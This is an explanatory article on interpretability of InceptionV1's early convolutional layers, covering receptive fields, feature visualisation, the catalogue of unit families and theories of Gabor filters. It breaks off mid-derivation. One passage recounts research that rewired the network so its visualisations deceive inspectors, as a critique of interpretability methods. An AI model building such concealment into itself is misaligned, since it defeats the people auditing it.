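# Early vision units in convolutional image classifiers

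## The network, its early layers and the tools for reading a unit

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a score for each category in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". It computes these scores through layers of simple detectors. The first few layers, known as early vision, contain detectors that respond to small local patterns such as edges, changes of colour, textures, curves and the borders of objects. These patterns come from training rather than from an engineer's specification. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers in many small steps until the scores fit the labels of a large set of photographs.

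Much of the detailed work on early vision concerns one network, InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet, and it set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Newer classifiers have long been more accurate, and InceptionV1 is now of interest because people have examined it so closely. A catalogue published in 2020 sorts all 1,056 detectors in its first five layers into families of similar ones.

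The early layers were a practical place to start. The first five hold roughly a tenth of InceptionV1's around 10,000 detectors, few enough for a small group to inspect one by one. Only a few sets of weights separate these detectors from the pixels. The patterns they detect are also simple enough to draw, so an experimenter can make test images as needed.

### From pixels to a unit's response

A colour photograph consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of channels and produces a new stack using filters. A filter (or kernel) is a small grid of learned weights. The layer places the filter over a patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and writes the result into an output channel. It then shifts the filter by a distance called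 the stride and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the input. A unit is one output channel together with the filter that produces it. Many papers call it a "neuron" instead.

Two further operations follow. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling slides a window over each channel and keeps only the largest number inside it, which shrinks the grid and discards some information about exact position. A single row of eight pixels, dark at both ends and bright in the middle, is enough to show all of this with a filter of three weights and a bias of zero:

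| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Brightness of the pixels | 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, 0, 0 |
| After the filter (−1, 0, +1), stride 1 | 0, 9, 9, 0, −9, −9 |
| After the ReLU | 0, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0 |
| After max pooling, width 2, stride 2 | 9, 9, 0 |

The filter subtracts the left pixel from the right one, so it gives a positive number where dark turns to bright and a negative number where bright turns to dark. The ReLU sets the negative number to zero, so detecting both edges requires another unit with the signs reversed.

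The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect the unit's response at one position. In the example, each number in the filtered row depends on three pixels. The first pooled number covers two filter positions, so it depends on the first four pixels. The second depends on the third to the sixth. A second filter of width 2, laid over the pooled row, would depend on six pixels. Receptive fields grow with every layer, and they grow faster after a stride greater than 1.

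### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The network takes a 224 × 224 pixel image as input. The table covers the first five layers and the two pooling steps between them.

| Layer | Filter and stride | Units | Output grid | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7, stride 2 | 64 | 112×112 | 2 | 1 + 6×1 = 7 |
| max pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | – | 56×56 | 4 | 7 + 2×2 = 11 |
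| conv2d1 | 1×1, stride 1 | 64 | 56×56 | 4 | 11 + 0×4 = 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3, stride 1 | 192 | 56×56 | 4 | 11 + 2×4 = 19 |
| max pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | – | 28×28 | 8 | 19 + 2×4 = 27 |
| mixed3a | four branches, up to 5×5 | 256 | 28×28 | 8 | 27 + 4×8 = 59 |
| mixed3b | four branches, up to 5×5 | 480 | 28×28 | 8 | 59 + 4×8 = 91 |

The sums in the last column use a rule that Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive for networks of any shape in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. A layer with a filter of width *k* adds (*k* − 1) × *j* pixels to the width of the receptive field, where *j* is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. A stride of *s* then multiplies *j* by *s* for the next layer. ReLUs don't change the field's size because each acts on one position at a time. Where a network splits into branches with properly aligned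 outputs, the path with the largest receptive field determines the size.

Each of the two "mixed" layers runs four branches in parallel on the same input and stacks their outputs into one set of channels. All four branches use 1×1 filters, which cover a single position and so only mix channels. Szegedy and colleagues placed small sets of these before the 3×3 and 5×5 filters to reduce the number of channels, and therefore the computation the larger filters require.

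| Branch | Units in mixed3a | Widest field | Units in mixed3b | Widest field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 64 | 27 | 128 | 59 |
| 1×1, then 3×3 | 128 (after 96) | 43 | 192 (after 128) | 75 |
| 1×1, then 5×5 | 32 (after 16) | 59 | 96 (after 32) | 91 |
| 3×3 max pooling, then 1×1 | 32 | 43 | 64 | 75 |

These figures agree with the architecture that Szegedy and colleagues published. Their table lists conv2d1 as a "reduction" step inside the second convolution rather than as a separate layer, even though it takes in 64 channels and gives out 64. The catalogue's count of 1,056 includes conv2d1 but excludes the reduction steps inside the mixed layers (the numbers after "after" above), which have another 272 channels. The published parameter count for the first convolution is 2.7K, whereas 64 filters of 7×7 weights over three colours need 9,408. This mismatch does not affect the number of units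 or the size of their fields.

The receptive field of 91 pixels, about two fifths of the image's width, is an upper limit. Only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b reaches it, and even there the outer pixels have little influence. Two stacked filters of width 3 have a combined field five pixels wide, but the middle pixel can reach the output by three routes and each end pixel by only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in a roughly Gaussian way, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

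### Feature visualisation

The layout of a network does not show what pattern a unit responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out seven kinds of evidence that can support a claim about that pattern. Three come from the weights into and out of the unit. The other four come from its responses to images and rely on feature visualisation, dataset examples and tuning curves.

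Feature visualisation constructs an image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. Starting from random noise, the computer repeatedly calculates how small changes to each part of the image would affect the unit's response, then alters the image to increase it. Alone, this produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit but resembles nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suppressed the noise in two ways. They adjusted the image as a sum of waves with independent colours instead of pixel by pixel. Before each of 2,560 steps, they also shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again, so that only patterns that survive these small changes would build up.

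The method's strength is that everything in the finished image is there because it raised the unit's response, whereas a photograph also contains much that merely happened to be in the frame. But one image shows only one way to excite the unit. For unit 143 of mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, the basic procedure produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon that activated the unit because its colour and texture were close enough to dog fur. The same technique showed that unit 55 of mixed4e is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things, in this case cats, foxes and cars.

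Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues take the objection much further in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They first altered InceptionV1 so that its visualisations were false. They added a small classifier that separates photographs from synthetic images, and wired it so that a unit followed the network's "feather" unit on photographs and a different unit on synthetic images. Falsifying every visualisation in the last layer this way reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. This shows only that such deception is possible, since nobody suspects that ordinary training produces such a circuit. Their more important test used the unaltered network. They compared the activity that visualisations of the final, class-specific units caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar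 as the activity caused by photographs of unrelated classes.

The test used images made for the last layer, so it did not assess visualisations made for conv2d2 or mixed3a, which have far fewer layers to pass through. The theoretical part of the paper does apply to early units. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum is not enough to predict its other values, even when the function is just a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant. A conv2d0 unit before its ReLU is such a function, with 147 inputs. The image that excites it most, within the permitted range of brightness, has the highest value wherever the weight is positive and the lowest wherever it is negative, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes. This hardly matters in conv2d0, because one can display the weights themselves as a small colour picture. From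 conv2d1 onwards, the weights apply to the outputs of other units instead of colours, so one can't display them this way. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, which seems the right rule for a catalogue too.

### Dataset examples

Researchers can also run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's response at each position, and look at the crops that excite it. These crops are called dataset examples. They show how the unit responds to the kind of image the network was trained on, and they seem to guide human readers better than synthetic visualisations do. Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict a unit's responses to new images after seeing images that excited it strongly.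 People were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic visualisations, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were significantly more accurate with natural photographs, and also faster and more confident. The advantage held across most layers, for both experts and lay participants.

However, the photographs that excite a unit most can share features that the unit does not detect. Unit 379 of mixed3b responds to curves at a particular angle, but many of its top photographs show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might well mistake it for a clock detector. The unit's response to a crop is a single number, which does not show which part of the crop caused it.

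The usual practice of showing only the strongest examples causes a separate problem, because strong responses are rare. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that unit 379 responds above zero in about 11 per cent of cases, and that most of those responses are weak. A page of top examples therefore leaves out nearly everything the unit does, and could hide a second kind of pattern that excites it only moderately. To address this, the researchers sampled images from the whole range of responses, including the negative values that the ReLU would set to zero, and sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing how strongly each had excited the unit. The strongest responses came from clean curves, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off angle. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images with no arcs, and the most negative from curves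 facing well away from the preferred direction. This gradation is much better evidence than the top examples alone, but the sorting takes hours per unit, so few units in a catalogue of a thousand will be studied this way.

### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a unit's response against one property of the image while the experimenter holds the others fixed. Neuroscientists have long used such curves to describe cells in the visual system. To measure orientation tuning, an experimenter draws a line or curve at a series of angles and records the response to each. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues (2021) measured tuning curves for units that respond where fine detail meets coarse, using artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. Experimenters can also use photographs. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated images that excited one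 curve detector in mixed3b, its response fell smoothly while that of another detector, tuned to the next angle, rose. Tuning curves show more directly than visualisations or top examples that a group of units detects the same pattern at different angles.

A tuning curve shows only how a unit responds to the properties varied in the test images. A curve measured with grey lines cannot reveal a preference for red, and a flat curve may mean that the unit ignores the property being varied or that some other feature of the test images was wrong for it. In *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) used biological neurons to test the idea that every classic tuning curve is a slice through a landscape with many more dimensions. They first found images that made each neuron respond as strongly as possible, then measured tuning around those peaks, where the responses formed smooth,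 bell-shaped hills.

An artificial unit's response can change more abruptly. Cammarata and colleagues varied the angle and curvature of drawn curves together and plotted the responses of mixed3b curve detectors as a map. The map had thin streaks where changes in the drawing that a person could barely see moved the response by several standard deviations. They report the same sensitivity as early as conv2d1. Some of the drawings also excited the units far more than photographs do, up to 24 standard deviations above the average response to the dataset, so the height of a tuning curve measured with synthetic images is a poor guide to how strongly a unit responds in ordinary use. A coarsely sampled curve, such as an orientation curve with a point every ten degrees, may look smooth even if the unit's response jumps between those points.

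## Sorting the 1,056 early units of InceptionV1 into families

The 2020 catalogue covers all 1,056 early units. It grew out of a project by Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, who wanted to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in the network. He and five colleagues spent far less time on most of the early units than the hours of hand-sorting that went into a single curve detector.

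The online journal Distill published the catalogue and introduced it as groundwork for detailed articles on particular parts of early vision. The larger aim was to reverse-engineer the network. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, split that job into two steps, first correctly understanding all the units and then understanding the weights connecting them. The order matters because a weight between two units means little to someone who doesn't know what either unit detects.

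### How the team examined each unit

The team relied mainly on four kinds of evidence: a unit's feature visualisation, its dataset examples, its weights from the previous layer and its weights to the next. Olah's slides use unit 409 of mixed4b, a deeper layer, to show how a visualisation can clarify what a unit detects when photographs leave it uncertain. Photographs of dogs activated the unit, but they did not show whether it detected a dog's head, only the snout, or a type of fur found on heads. The visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, which suggested that the unit detected the head.

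The weights offer a separate check. For example, one family of units in mixed3a responds to black-and-white images. The team confirmed this for the unit whose circuit they traced, since almost all its large incoming weights are negative and come from colour detectors. Readers can make such checks themselves in the published catalogue. Clicking on a unit shows its weights to the 50 most strongly connected units in the previous layer and the 50 in the next, with strength measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights between two units). Showing every unit's connections makes it harder for the team to present only the cases that suit them. The display includes most of a conv2d1 unit's 64 possible inputs, but it omits the weakest four fifths or so of a mixed3b unit's 256.

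The team wrote whole articles about a few families, such as the curve detectors, but gave many units only "a few minutes of cursory investigation". Even at five minutes each, 1,056 units would take 88 hours. In his slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. That would leave some 210 of the catalogue's units poorly understood. He did not define "quite well", so the estimate is best read as the team's impression of its own progress.

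Olah and colleagues sorted the units by judgement, without a formula. They put units in the same family when they seemed to detect one pattern in different orientations or colours, and a layer often contained a dozen such units. For the families they studied most closely, they could check this judgement with rotated images. They count a unit as a curve detector only if it responds to a simple curve, and they exclude units that combine curves into circles, spirals or S-shapes, as well as units that prefer straight lines or sharp corners. Exclusions like these help anyone who wants to repeat the sorting, but most families in the catalogue have only a name and a sentence or two of description.

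### The families, layer by layer

The full sorting is available as five data files, one for each layer. The table below lists the main families, what their units respond to, and their sizes where the catalogue or a related article reports them.

| Layer (units) | Family | What its units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 (64) | Gabor filters | An edge or a few stripes at one orientation and position |
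| | Colour contrast | A change from one colour to a roughly complementary one (together with Gabor filters, about 85% of the layer) |
| conv2d1 (64) | Complex Gabor | An edge at one orientation, with some tolerance for its position and for which side is dark |
| | Gabor-like | Edges, with a weaker preference for one orientation |
| | Low frequency | Broad, gradual changes |
| | Colour contrast | The same colour changes as in conv2d0, with less dependence on exact position |
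| conv2d2 (192) | Lines | A single line, longer than a Gabor pattern (about 25%) |
| | Simple shapes | Tiny curves, corners, diverging lines and, in one unit, a tiny circle |
| | Textures | Hatching and other fine or coarse patterns; a few units respond to different textures on different sides |
| | Colour centre-surround | One colour in the middle and another around it |
| mixed3a (256) | Curves | Short curved lines at one orientation |
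| | High-low frequency | Fine detail on one side and coarse on the other (15 units, 6%) |
| | Black and white | The absence of colour |
| | Small circles and eyes | A small round shape |
| | Angles | Triangles and other meeting edges |
| | Brightness gradients | A gradual change from light to dark |
| | Fur precursors | Fur-like texture |
| mixed3b (480) | Boundaries | The border of an object, signalled by several cues |
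| | Curves | A curved line or border at one orientation (10 units, 2%) |
| | Curve-based shapes | Circles, spirals, S-shapes, divots and "evolutes" (curves that face away from the middle) |
| | Oriented fur | Fur that parts, like hair on a head |
| | Eyes and early heads | Eyes and, crudely, very small heads |
| | Colour centre-surround | As in conv2d2, over a larger area |

Dynamically Typed's newsletter account of the catalogue, *Distill*, gives the 85 per cent figure and reports more than a dozen families in mixed3b. The numbers of high-low frequency detectors and curve detectors come from *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and *Curve Detectors*.

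Two families thus account for all but about ten of the units in conv2d0, though many of their members are imperfect examples. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" describes the layer as "messy" compared with the first layers of other networks, and suggests that the training signal may have been too weak by the time it reached conv2d0. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser, two techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

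Variety increases in later layers. Lines are the largest group of shape detectors in conv2d2, with about 48 units, but the layer has just one detector of tiny circles. By mixed3b, a well-defined family such as the curve detectors makes up only a fiftieth of the layer. Variety increases partly because mixed3b has seven and a half times as many units as conv2d0. Its units also have much wider receptive fields and more varied inputs to combine. However, many families are larger or more elaborate versions of earlier ones, and the catalogue links them across layers. Colour contrast, for instance, appears in all five. Adding up the families in each layer would therefore overstate how many distinct kinds of pattern early vision detects.

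The catalogue shows considerably more structure than earlier descriptions did. It includes detectors for curves, boundaries, gradients and eyes as well as textures. Three years earlier, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* had described mixed3a and mixed3b simply as layers of textures.

Some units fit no family. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" reports many units in mixed3b that were too complex to describe as detectors of a simple pattern but not yet specific to an object. Such a unit might seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. An "other" group is a reasonable place for these units, but it should not be treated as a family, because its members have in common only that the cataloguer could not describe them. They may still be useful to the network. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity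 as a sum of a few learned patterns, to the same five layers and found that some seemingly uninterpretable units contribute to interpretable features.

### Choosing where one family ends

Sorting by appearance is the quickest method. It works well for lines and colour contrasts, but it would have misplaced the boundary detectors in mixed3b, whose visualisations and dataset examples look like those of edge or curve detectors. The boundary detectors have their own family because their incoming weights show that they combine several cues, including changes of colour and spatial frequency, and mostly respond to a change in either direction.

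Sorting units by how later layers use them can give a different answer again. Some units in mixed3a respond to triangles, but the next layer often uses them simply to detect several edges at once, or combines them with many other units to detect a convex boundary. Filing them as shape detectors would therefore describe what excites them better than what they contribute. Sorting only by use would also hide some distinctions. High-low frequency detectors help to build boundary detectors, so they might end up in one large family with every other boundary cue, and the catalogue would no longer record the contrast between fine and coarse detail that makes them distinctive.

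A cataloguer also has to decide how finely to divide the units. The ten curve detectors of mixed3b could stand alone or belong to a larger family with the spirals, circles and S-shapes. A narrow family is easier to test, because one can name the pattern its members share and the property that varies between them. Curve detectors, for example, all respond to curves but differ in the orientation they detect. "Textures" has no such property, so it is hard to say what would count against a unit's membership. But dividing too finely produces families with only one member, like the tiny circle detector in conv2d2, which leave nothing to compare.

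Mixed cases come in two forms. In conv2d2, shape detectors respond moderately to incomplete versions of their preferred pattern, so a unit that detects straight edges will respond somewhat to a small curve that touches the same line. Line and tiny-curve detectors therefore differ by degree, and a tuning curve can show where a unit lies between them. Polysemantic units are harder to sort because they respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues point out that this quickly complicates the reading of weights, since a connection between two units with five meanings each has 25 possible interpretations. Giving a polysemantic unit only one family label would hide most of what it does. A catalogue could instead list several labels for it or mark it as mixed.

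These choices also explain why automatic sorting is difficult. Members of a family often respond to different images. Two curve detectors with opposite orientations rarely respond to the same image patch, whereas a curve detector and a line detector often do. A program that grouped units by how often they respond together would therefore tend to split the curve family and mix its members with line detectors. Comparing weights directly has the same problem, because rotating a pattern moves its weights to different positions and onto different input units. A program could easily compare all of the pairs of units within the same layer, since the five layers contain only about 170,000, but it would need to recognise two units as similar despite a rotation or a change of colour, as a human does at a glance.

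### Comparison with automatic concept labels

A program can also name units one at a time. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues matched units against Broden, a large collection of images in which people had marked the regions that show particular objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used this method to analyse several networks, including InceptionV1.

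The program finds the regions of each image where a unit responds strongly and compares them with the regions marked for each concept. It divides the area the two share by the total area they cover together. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Under the rule in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), the unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

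Olah's team compared these labels with their own families and found many disagreements in mixed3b. Units that looked to them like detectors of curves, divots, boundaries or eyes weakly matched other concepts, often objects that such an early layer seemed unlikely to detect. The program matched unit 372 most closely with "cat", but the unit appeared to detect whiskers pointing to the left.

The scoring rule makes this kind of error easy. Suppose a cat fills 40 per cent of a photograph and its whiskers fill 3 per cent. A unit that responded to exactly the area of the whiskers would have an IoU with "cat" of 3/40, or 0.075, which is well above the threshold. If the collection had no label for whiskers, "cat" could easily be the best available name. The overlap would be correct, since whiskers are part of a cat, but it would be a mistake to read the label as a description of what the unit detects.

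The problem is more severe in a first layer, where most units detect edges. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed the method, published results for a network with 96 first-layer units. Only 13 passed the threshold, and they matched seven concepts: "sky", "veined", "frilly", "red", "yellow", "purple" and "blue". The colour names are plausible. Five units were labelled "veined", which may well stand for thin stripes at particular orientations, since the program's vocabulary had no better word for them. The 83 unnamed units may still be meaningful, since a person who is free to use the category "Gabor filter" can sort most of conv2d0.

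Automatic labelling does have advantages, however. The program applies the same rule to every unit, and anyone can run it again and get a score. Bau and colleagues also used it to test whether single units are worth naming, an assumption the catalogue relies on. As they gradually replaced a layer's units with random mixtures of units, fewer and fewer matched a concept. This suggests that individual units are easier to interpret than random combinations, although other combinations may be easier still. For early vision, the obvious improvement would be to give the program suitable labels by using a collection of images with marked edges, curves and colour changes at known orientations.

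### How far to trust a visual label

The catalogue represents each unit by its feature visualisation rather than its number. "An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" compares this to naming a variable in a program. A small picture of a curve is easier to remember than "mixed3b 379", and using it doesn't imply that it captures everything the unit does. Readers may still take the picture for a full description, just as a programmer may forget that a variable named "total" sometimes holds an average.

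The experiments on human prediction only partly support the sorting. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance, but predicting which images will excite a unit is easier than deciding which family it belongs to. Someone could predict well by noticing that a unit responds more strongly to round things, and still be unable to say whether it detects curves, circles or eyes. For most of the 1,056 units, a few minutes of inspection was enough to form a hypothesis but not to confirm it by the other methods that Geirhos and colleagues call for.

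A more direct test would ask several people to sort the same units independently and measure how often they agreed. The catalogue reports no such test, though running one on a sample would take little work. If people consistently agreed about curves but not about textures, the catalogue could include the level of agreement next to each family. Some of the material is easy to obtain. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, a page in an online viewer of InceptionV1, is set up to show a unit's visualisation with the ten photographs that excite it most and the crop responsible in each. A careful test would also need images that excite the unit only weakly.

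### Whether the families are real

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* calls its families "ad-hoc, human defined collections of features". Its authors suspect that some are "real", but consider many others to be categories of convenience or have little confidence in them. The families are meant to help researchers find their way around the network and divide the work of understanding it. The paper leaves open whether they reflect natural clusters or are "ultimately somewhat arbitrary".

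The authors defend sorting the units into families by comparing it with the creation of the periodic table. According to a popular story, Dmitri Mendeleev wrote the properties of each element on a card and rearranged the cards until he saw a pattern. The authors acknowledge that some historians doubt the cards existed, but they argue that organising things can be valuable before anyone has a theory to justify the arrangement. Biologists likewise classified species before they had genetics or the theory of evolution. The authors also ask whether there might be a "periodic table" of simple visual features that holds across networks.

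Mendeleev's table owes much of its authority to the fact that he used it to predict elements chemists had not yet found. The catalogue can usefully be judged by the same standard, which some families can meet. If the curve detectors in a layer covered every orientation except one, it would be reasonable to look for a unit that detects the missing orientation. One could also predict that the same families will appear in a different network. A loose category such as "textures" can't be used to predict missing units, because nothing determines what its next member should be.

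Some evidence for these families does not depend on human sorting. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has two separate branches in its first two layers, which let its designers train it on two processors. Voss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Branch Specialization* that, in the first layer, black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and low-frequency colour detectors in the other. The designers did not specify this division, yet it closely matches the two main families of conv2d0.

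Similarly, all 30 curve-related units in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer are in the 5×5 branch, as Dynamically Typed notes in an account of the same article. That branch holds 96 of the layer's 480 units, so a random arrangement would put only about six of the 30 there. This suggests that the curve-related units are not an arbitrary collection. But the 5×5 branch also has the widest receptive field in the layer, and the curves have a radius of around 60 pixels, so units that detect large shapes may have formed there because the filters were big enough. Since curves, spirals and circles all share the branch, the evidence supports a broad group of curve-related units better than it supports the finer divisions within that group.

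## Why first-layer filters become oriented and localised

Gabor filters are one of the two main families in conv2d0, and similar filters form in the first layers of many other image classifiers. They are oriented, meaning they respond best to edges or stripes at one angle, and localised, meaning their large weights are grouped in one part of the patch. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these properties, most of which account for one better than the other. Testing these explanations first requires a way to decide whether a given filter is a Gabor.

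### The Gabor formula

A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope that fades away from the centre:

G(x, y) = A · exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ − φ)

Here x and y are distances from the filter's centre, x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ is the distance across the stripes, and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ is the distance along them.

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| A | The overall strength of the weights |
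| Centre (two numbers) | Where in the patch the envelope peaks |
| θ | The direction in which light and dark alternate; the stripes run at right angles to it |
| λ | The wavelength, or distance from one bright stripe to the next (spatial frequency is 1/λ) |
| σ | The width of the envelope across the stripes |
| γ | The aspect ratio; at 0.5 the envelope is twice as long along the stripes as across them |
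| φ | The phase, or where the bright and dark stripes fall within the envelope |

The ratio of σ to λ determines how many stripes are visible. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses a bank of 42 Gabor filters, most of them with two to four visible oscillations and an aspect ratio of 0.5, values that come from measurements of biological neurons. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) uses a round envelope (γ = 1) with σ = 2.201 and λ = 5.66 pixels. With those values and A = 1, a row of seven weights through the centre looks like this for two choices of phase:

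| Position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0 | −0.39 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| φ = π/2 | 0.07 | −0.53 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.53 | −0.07 |

The filter responds to a bright line between dark sides when φ = 0, and to an edge where dark turns to bright when φ = π/2. Adding π to the phase reverses the sign of every weight. Gabor filters in InceptionV1 almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, as expected in a network with ReLUs.

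### Fitting the formula to a learned filter

The formula doesn't include colour, so the first step is to reduce the 147 weights of a conv2d0 filter to a single 7×7 grid. A singular value decomposition finds the grid and the mixture of red, green and blue whose product comes closest to the original weights. A Fourier transform then rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, and the strongest wave gives starting values for θ and λ. The average position in the grid, with each position counted in proportion to the square of its weight, gives a starting centre, and the spread around that centre gives a starting σ. An optimiser then adjusts all eight parameters to minimise the squared difference between the formula and the weights. The optimiser can settle on a poor fit, so running it from several starting phases and keeping the best result helps.

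The usual score is the share of variation explained, R² = 1 − Σ(w − G)² / Σ(w − w̄)², where w̄ is the average weight. Eight adjustable numbers can fit many patterns, so a high R² alone is weak evidence, and the same procedure should also be run on random filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) shows the need for this comparison with a simpler score, the height of the strongest wave in a filter's Fourier transform relative to the average. Filters trained in the standard way scored 1.99 and untrained random ones 1.73, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each group.

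The fit should also be compared with a plain sinusoid cut off at the edge of the patch, which has only four parameters. In the example above, the envelope is still at 40 per cent of its peak at the outermost pixel. A seven-pixel filter covers only the middle of it, so a truncated sinusoid may fit nearly as well. If the fitted σ is wider than the patch, the filter is oriented, but the fit gives no evidence that it is localised.

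Another test is to replace the learned filter with its fitted version and measure how much accuracy the network loses. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, did this with a small set of idealised filters in the modern network ConvNeXt. Filters chosen to match the spatial spread of the learned ones preserved accuracy better than filters chosen to minimise the squared difference. A cataloguer who cares about what a filter does should therefore measure both how closely the substitute fits and how much accuracy the network loses with it.

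### Filter size and the messy filters of InceptionV1

The first-layer filters are 11×11 in AlexNet and 7×7 in ResNet, a later classifier, which is large enough to show a stripe or two and part of the envelope. VGG, another widely used classifier, has 3×3 first-layer filters, which are too small to identify as Gabors. At that size, only the middle three values of the rows above remain, 0.40, 1.00, 0.40 and −0.81, 0, 0.81, and these can't be distinguished from a simple blur and a simple difference. Fitting the Gabor formula doesn't help either, because it has eight parameters and a 3×3 filter has only nine weights.

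Such networks can still detect edges. In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) found that the combined effect of all the first-layer filters in a VGG network emphasised edges. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover 7×7 pixels, so a Gabor-like pattern could form across several layers without appearing in any single filter. The expanded weights or a tuning curve could reveal such a pattern.

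InceptionV1 has large enough filters, but many are untidy. The weak training signal mentioned earlier is a plausible cause. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) shows that in AlexNet, rough Gabor prototypes appear first and the rest of training sharpens them. A layer that received only a weak signal might well stop at the prototypes, although no one seems to have tested this in InceptionV1.

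### Six explanations

The table gives each explanation's starting point, the kind of filter it predicts, and the kind of system researchers have worked it out for.

| Explanation | Starting point | Predicted filter | Worked out for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Two pixels' covariance depends only on their displacement | Sinusoid across the whole patch | Unsupervised learning |
| Sparse coding and independent components | A reward for rare, strong responses | Oriented and localised | Unsupervised learning |
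| Higher-order statistics | Gradient descent on non-Gaussian images | Localised, but without orientation | Small supervised networks, synthetic images |
| Invariance | An output that stays the same when the image shifts | Sinusoid across the whole image | Networks with complex-number weights |
| Supervised gradients | The pixels that most affect the output | Edge detectors, as a group | Full-sized supervised classifiers |
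| Scale-space axioms | Requirements for an ideal vision system | Gaussian derivatives | No training at all |

### Covariance and sinusoids

The covariance of two pixels measures how much their values vary together. In a large collection of photographs, it depends almost entirely on the displacement between the pixels, because neighbouring pixels on the left of an image vary together in much the same way as neighbouring pixels on the right. This property, called stationarity, is enough to produce striped filters.

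Take a row of N pixels and join its ends into a ring, so that every pixel has the same surroundings. Let c(d) be the covariance of two pixels d steps apart, and let C be the matrix of all these covariances. Now apply C to a wave that completes k cycles around the ring, with values v_j = exp(2πikj/N). Writing d = m − j, the result at pixel m is

(Cv)_m = Σ_j c(m − j) exp(2πikj/N) = [Σ_d c(d) exp(−2πikd/N)] · v_m

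The bracket is the same for every pixel, so C only rescales the wave. This makes the wave an eigenvector of C. The bracket is its eigenvalue, which is the average power of the images at frequency k. Since c(d) = c(−d), the eigenvalue is real, and the cosine and sine parts of the wave are eigenvectors too. For example, with four pixels and covariances of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, C multiplies (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0.2. In two dimensions, the same steps give the eigenvector exp(2πi(kx + ly)/N), a pattern of stripes whose angle and spacing depend on k and l.

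These stripes cover the whole patch at equal strength. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and when Ricci and colleagues ran it on 64×64 patches of ImageNet photographs, the filters oscillated across the entire patch, as the derivation predicts. A localised filter is a sum of waves of different frequencies, which generally have different eigenvalues, so the sum is not an eigenvector. Orientation is not guaranteed either. If power depends only on the spacing of the stripes, waves with the same spacing but different angles share an eigenvalue, and a checkerboard made from two of them is as good a solution as either wave alone.

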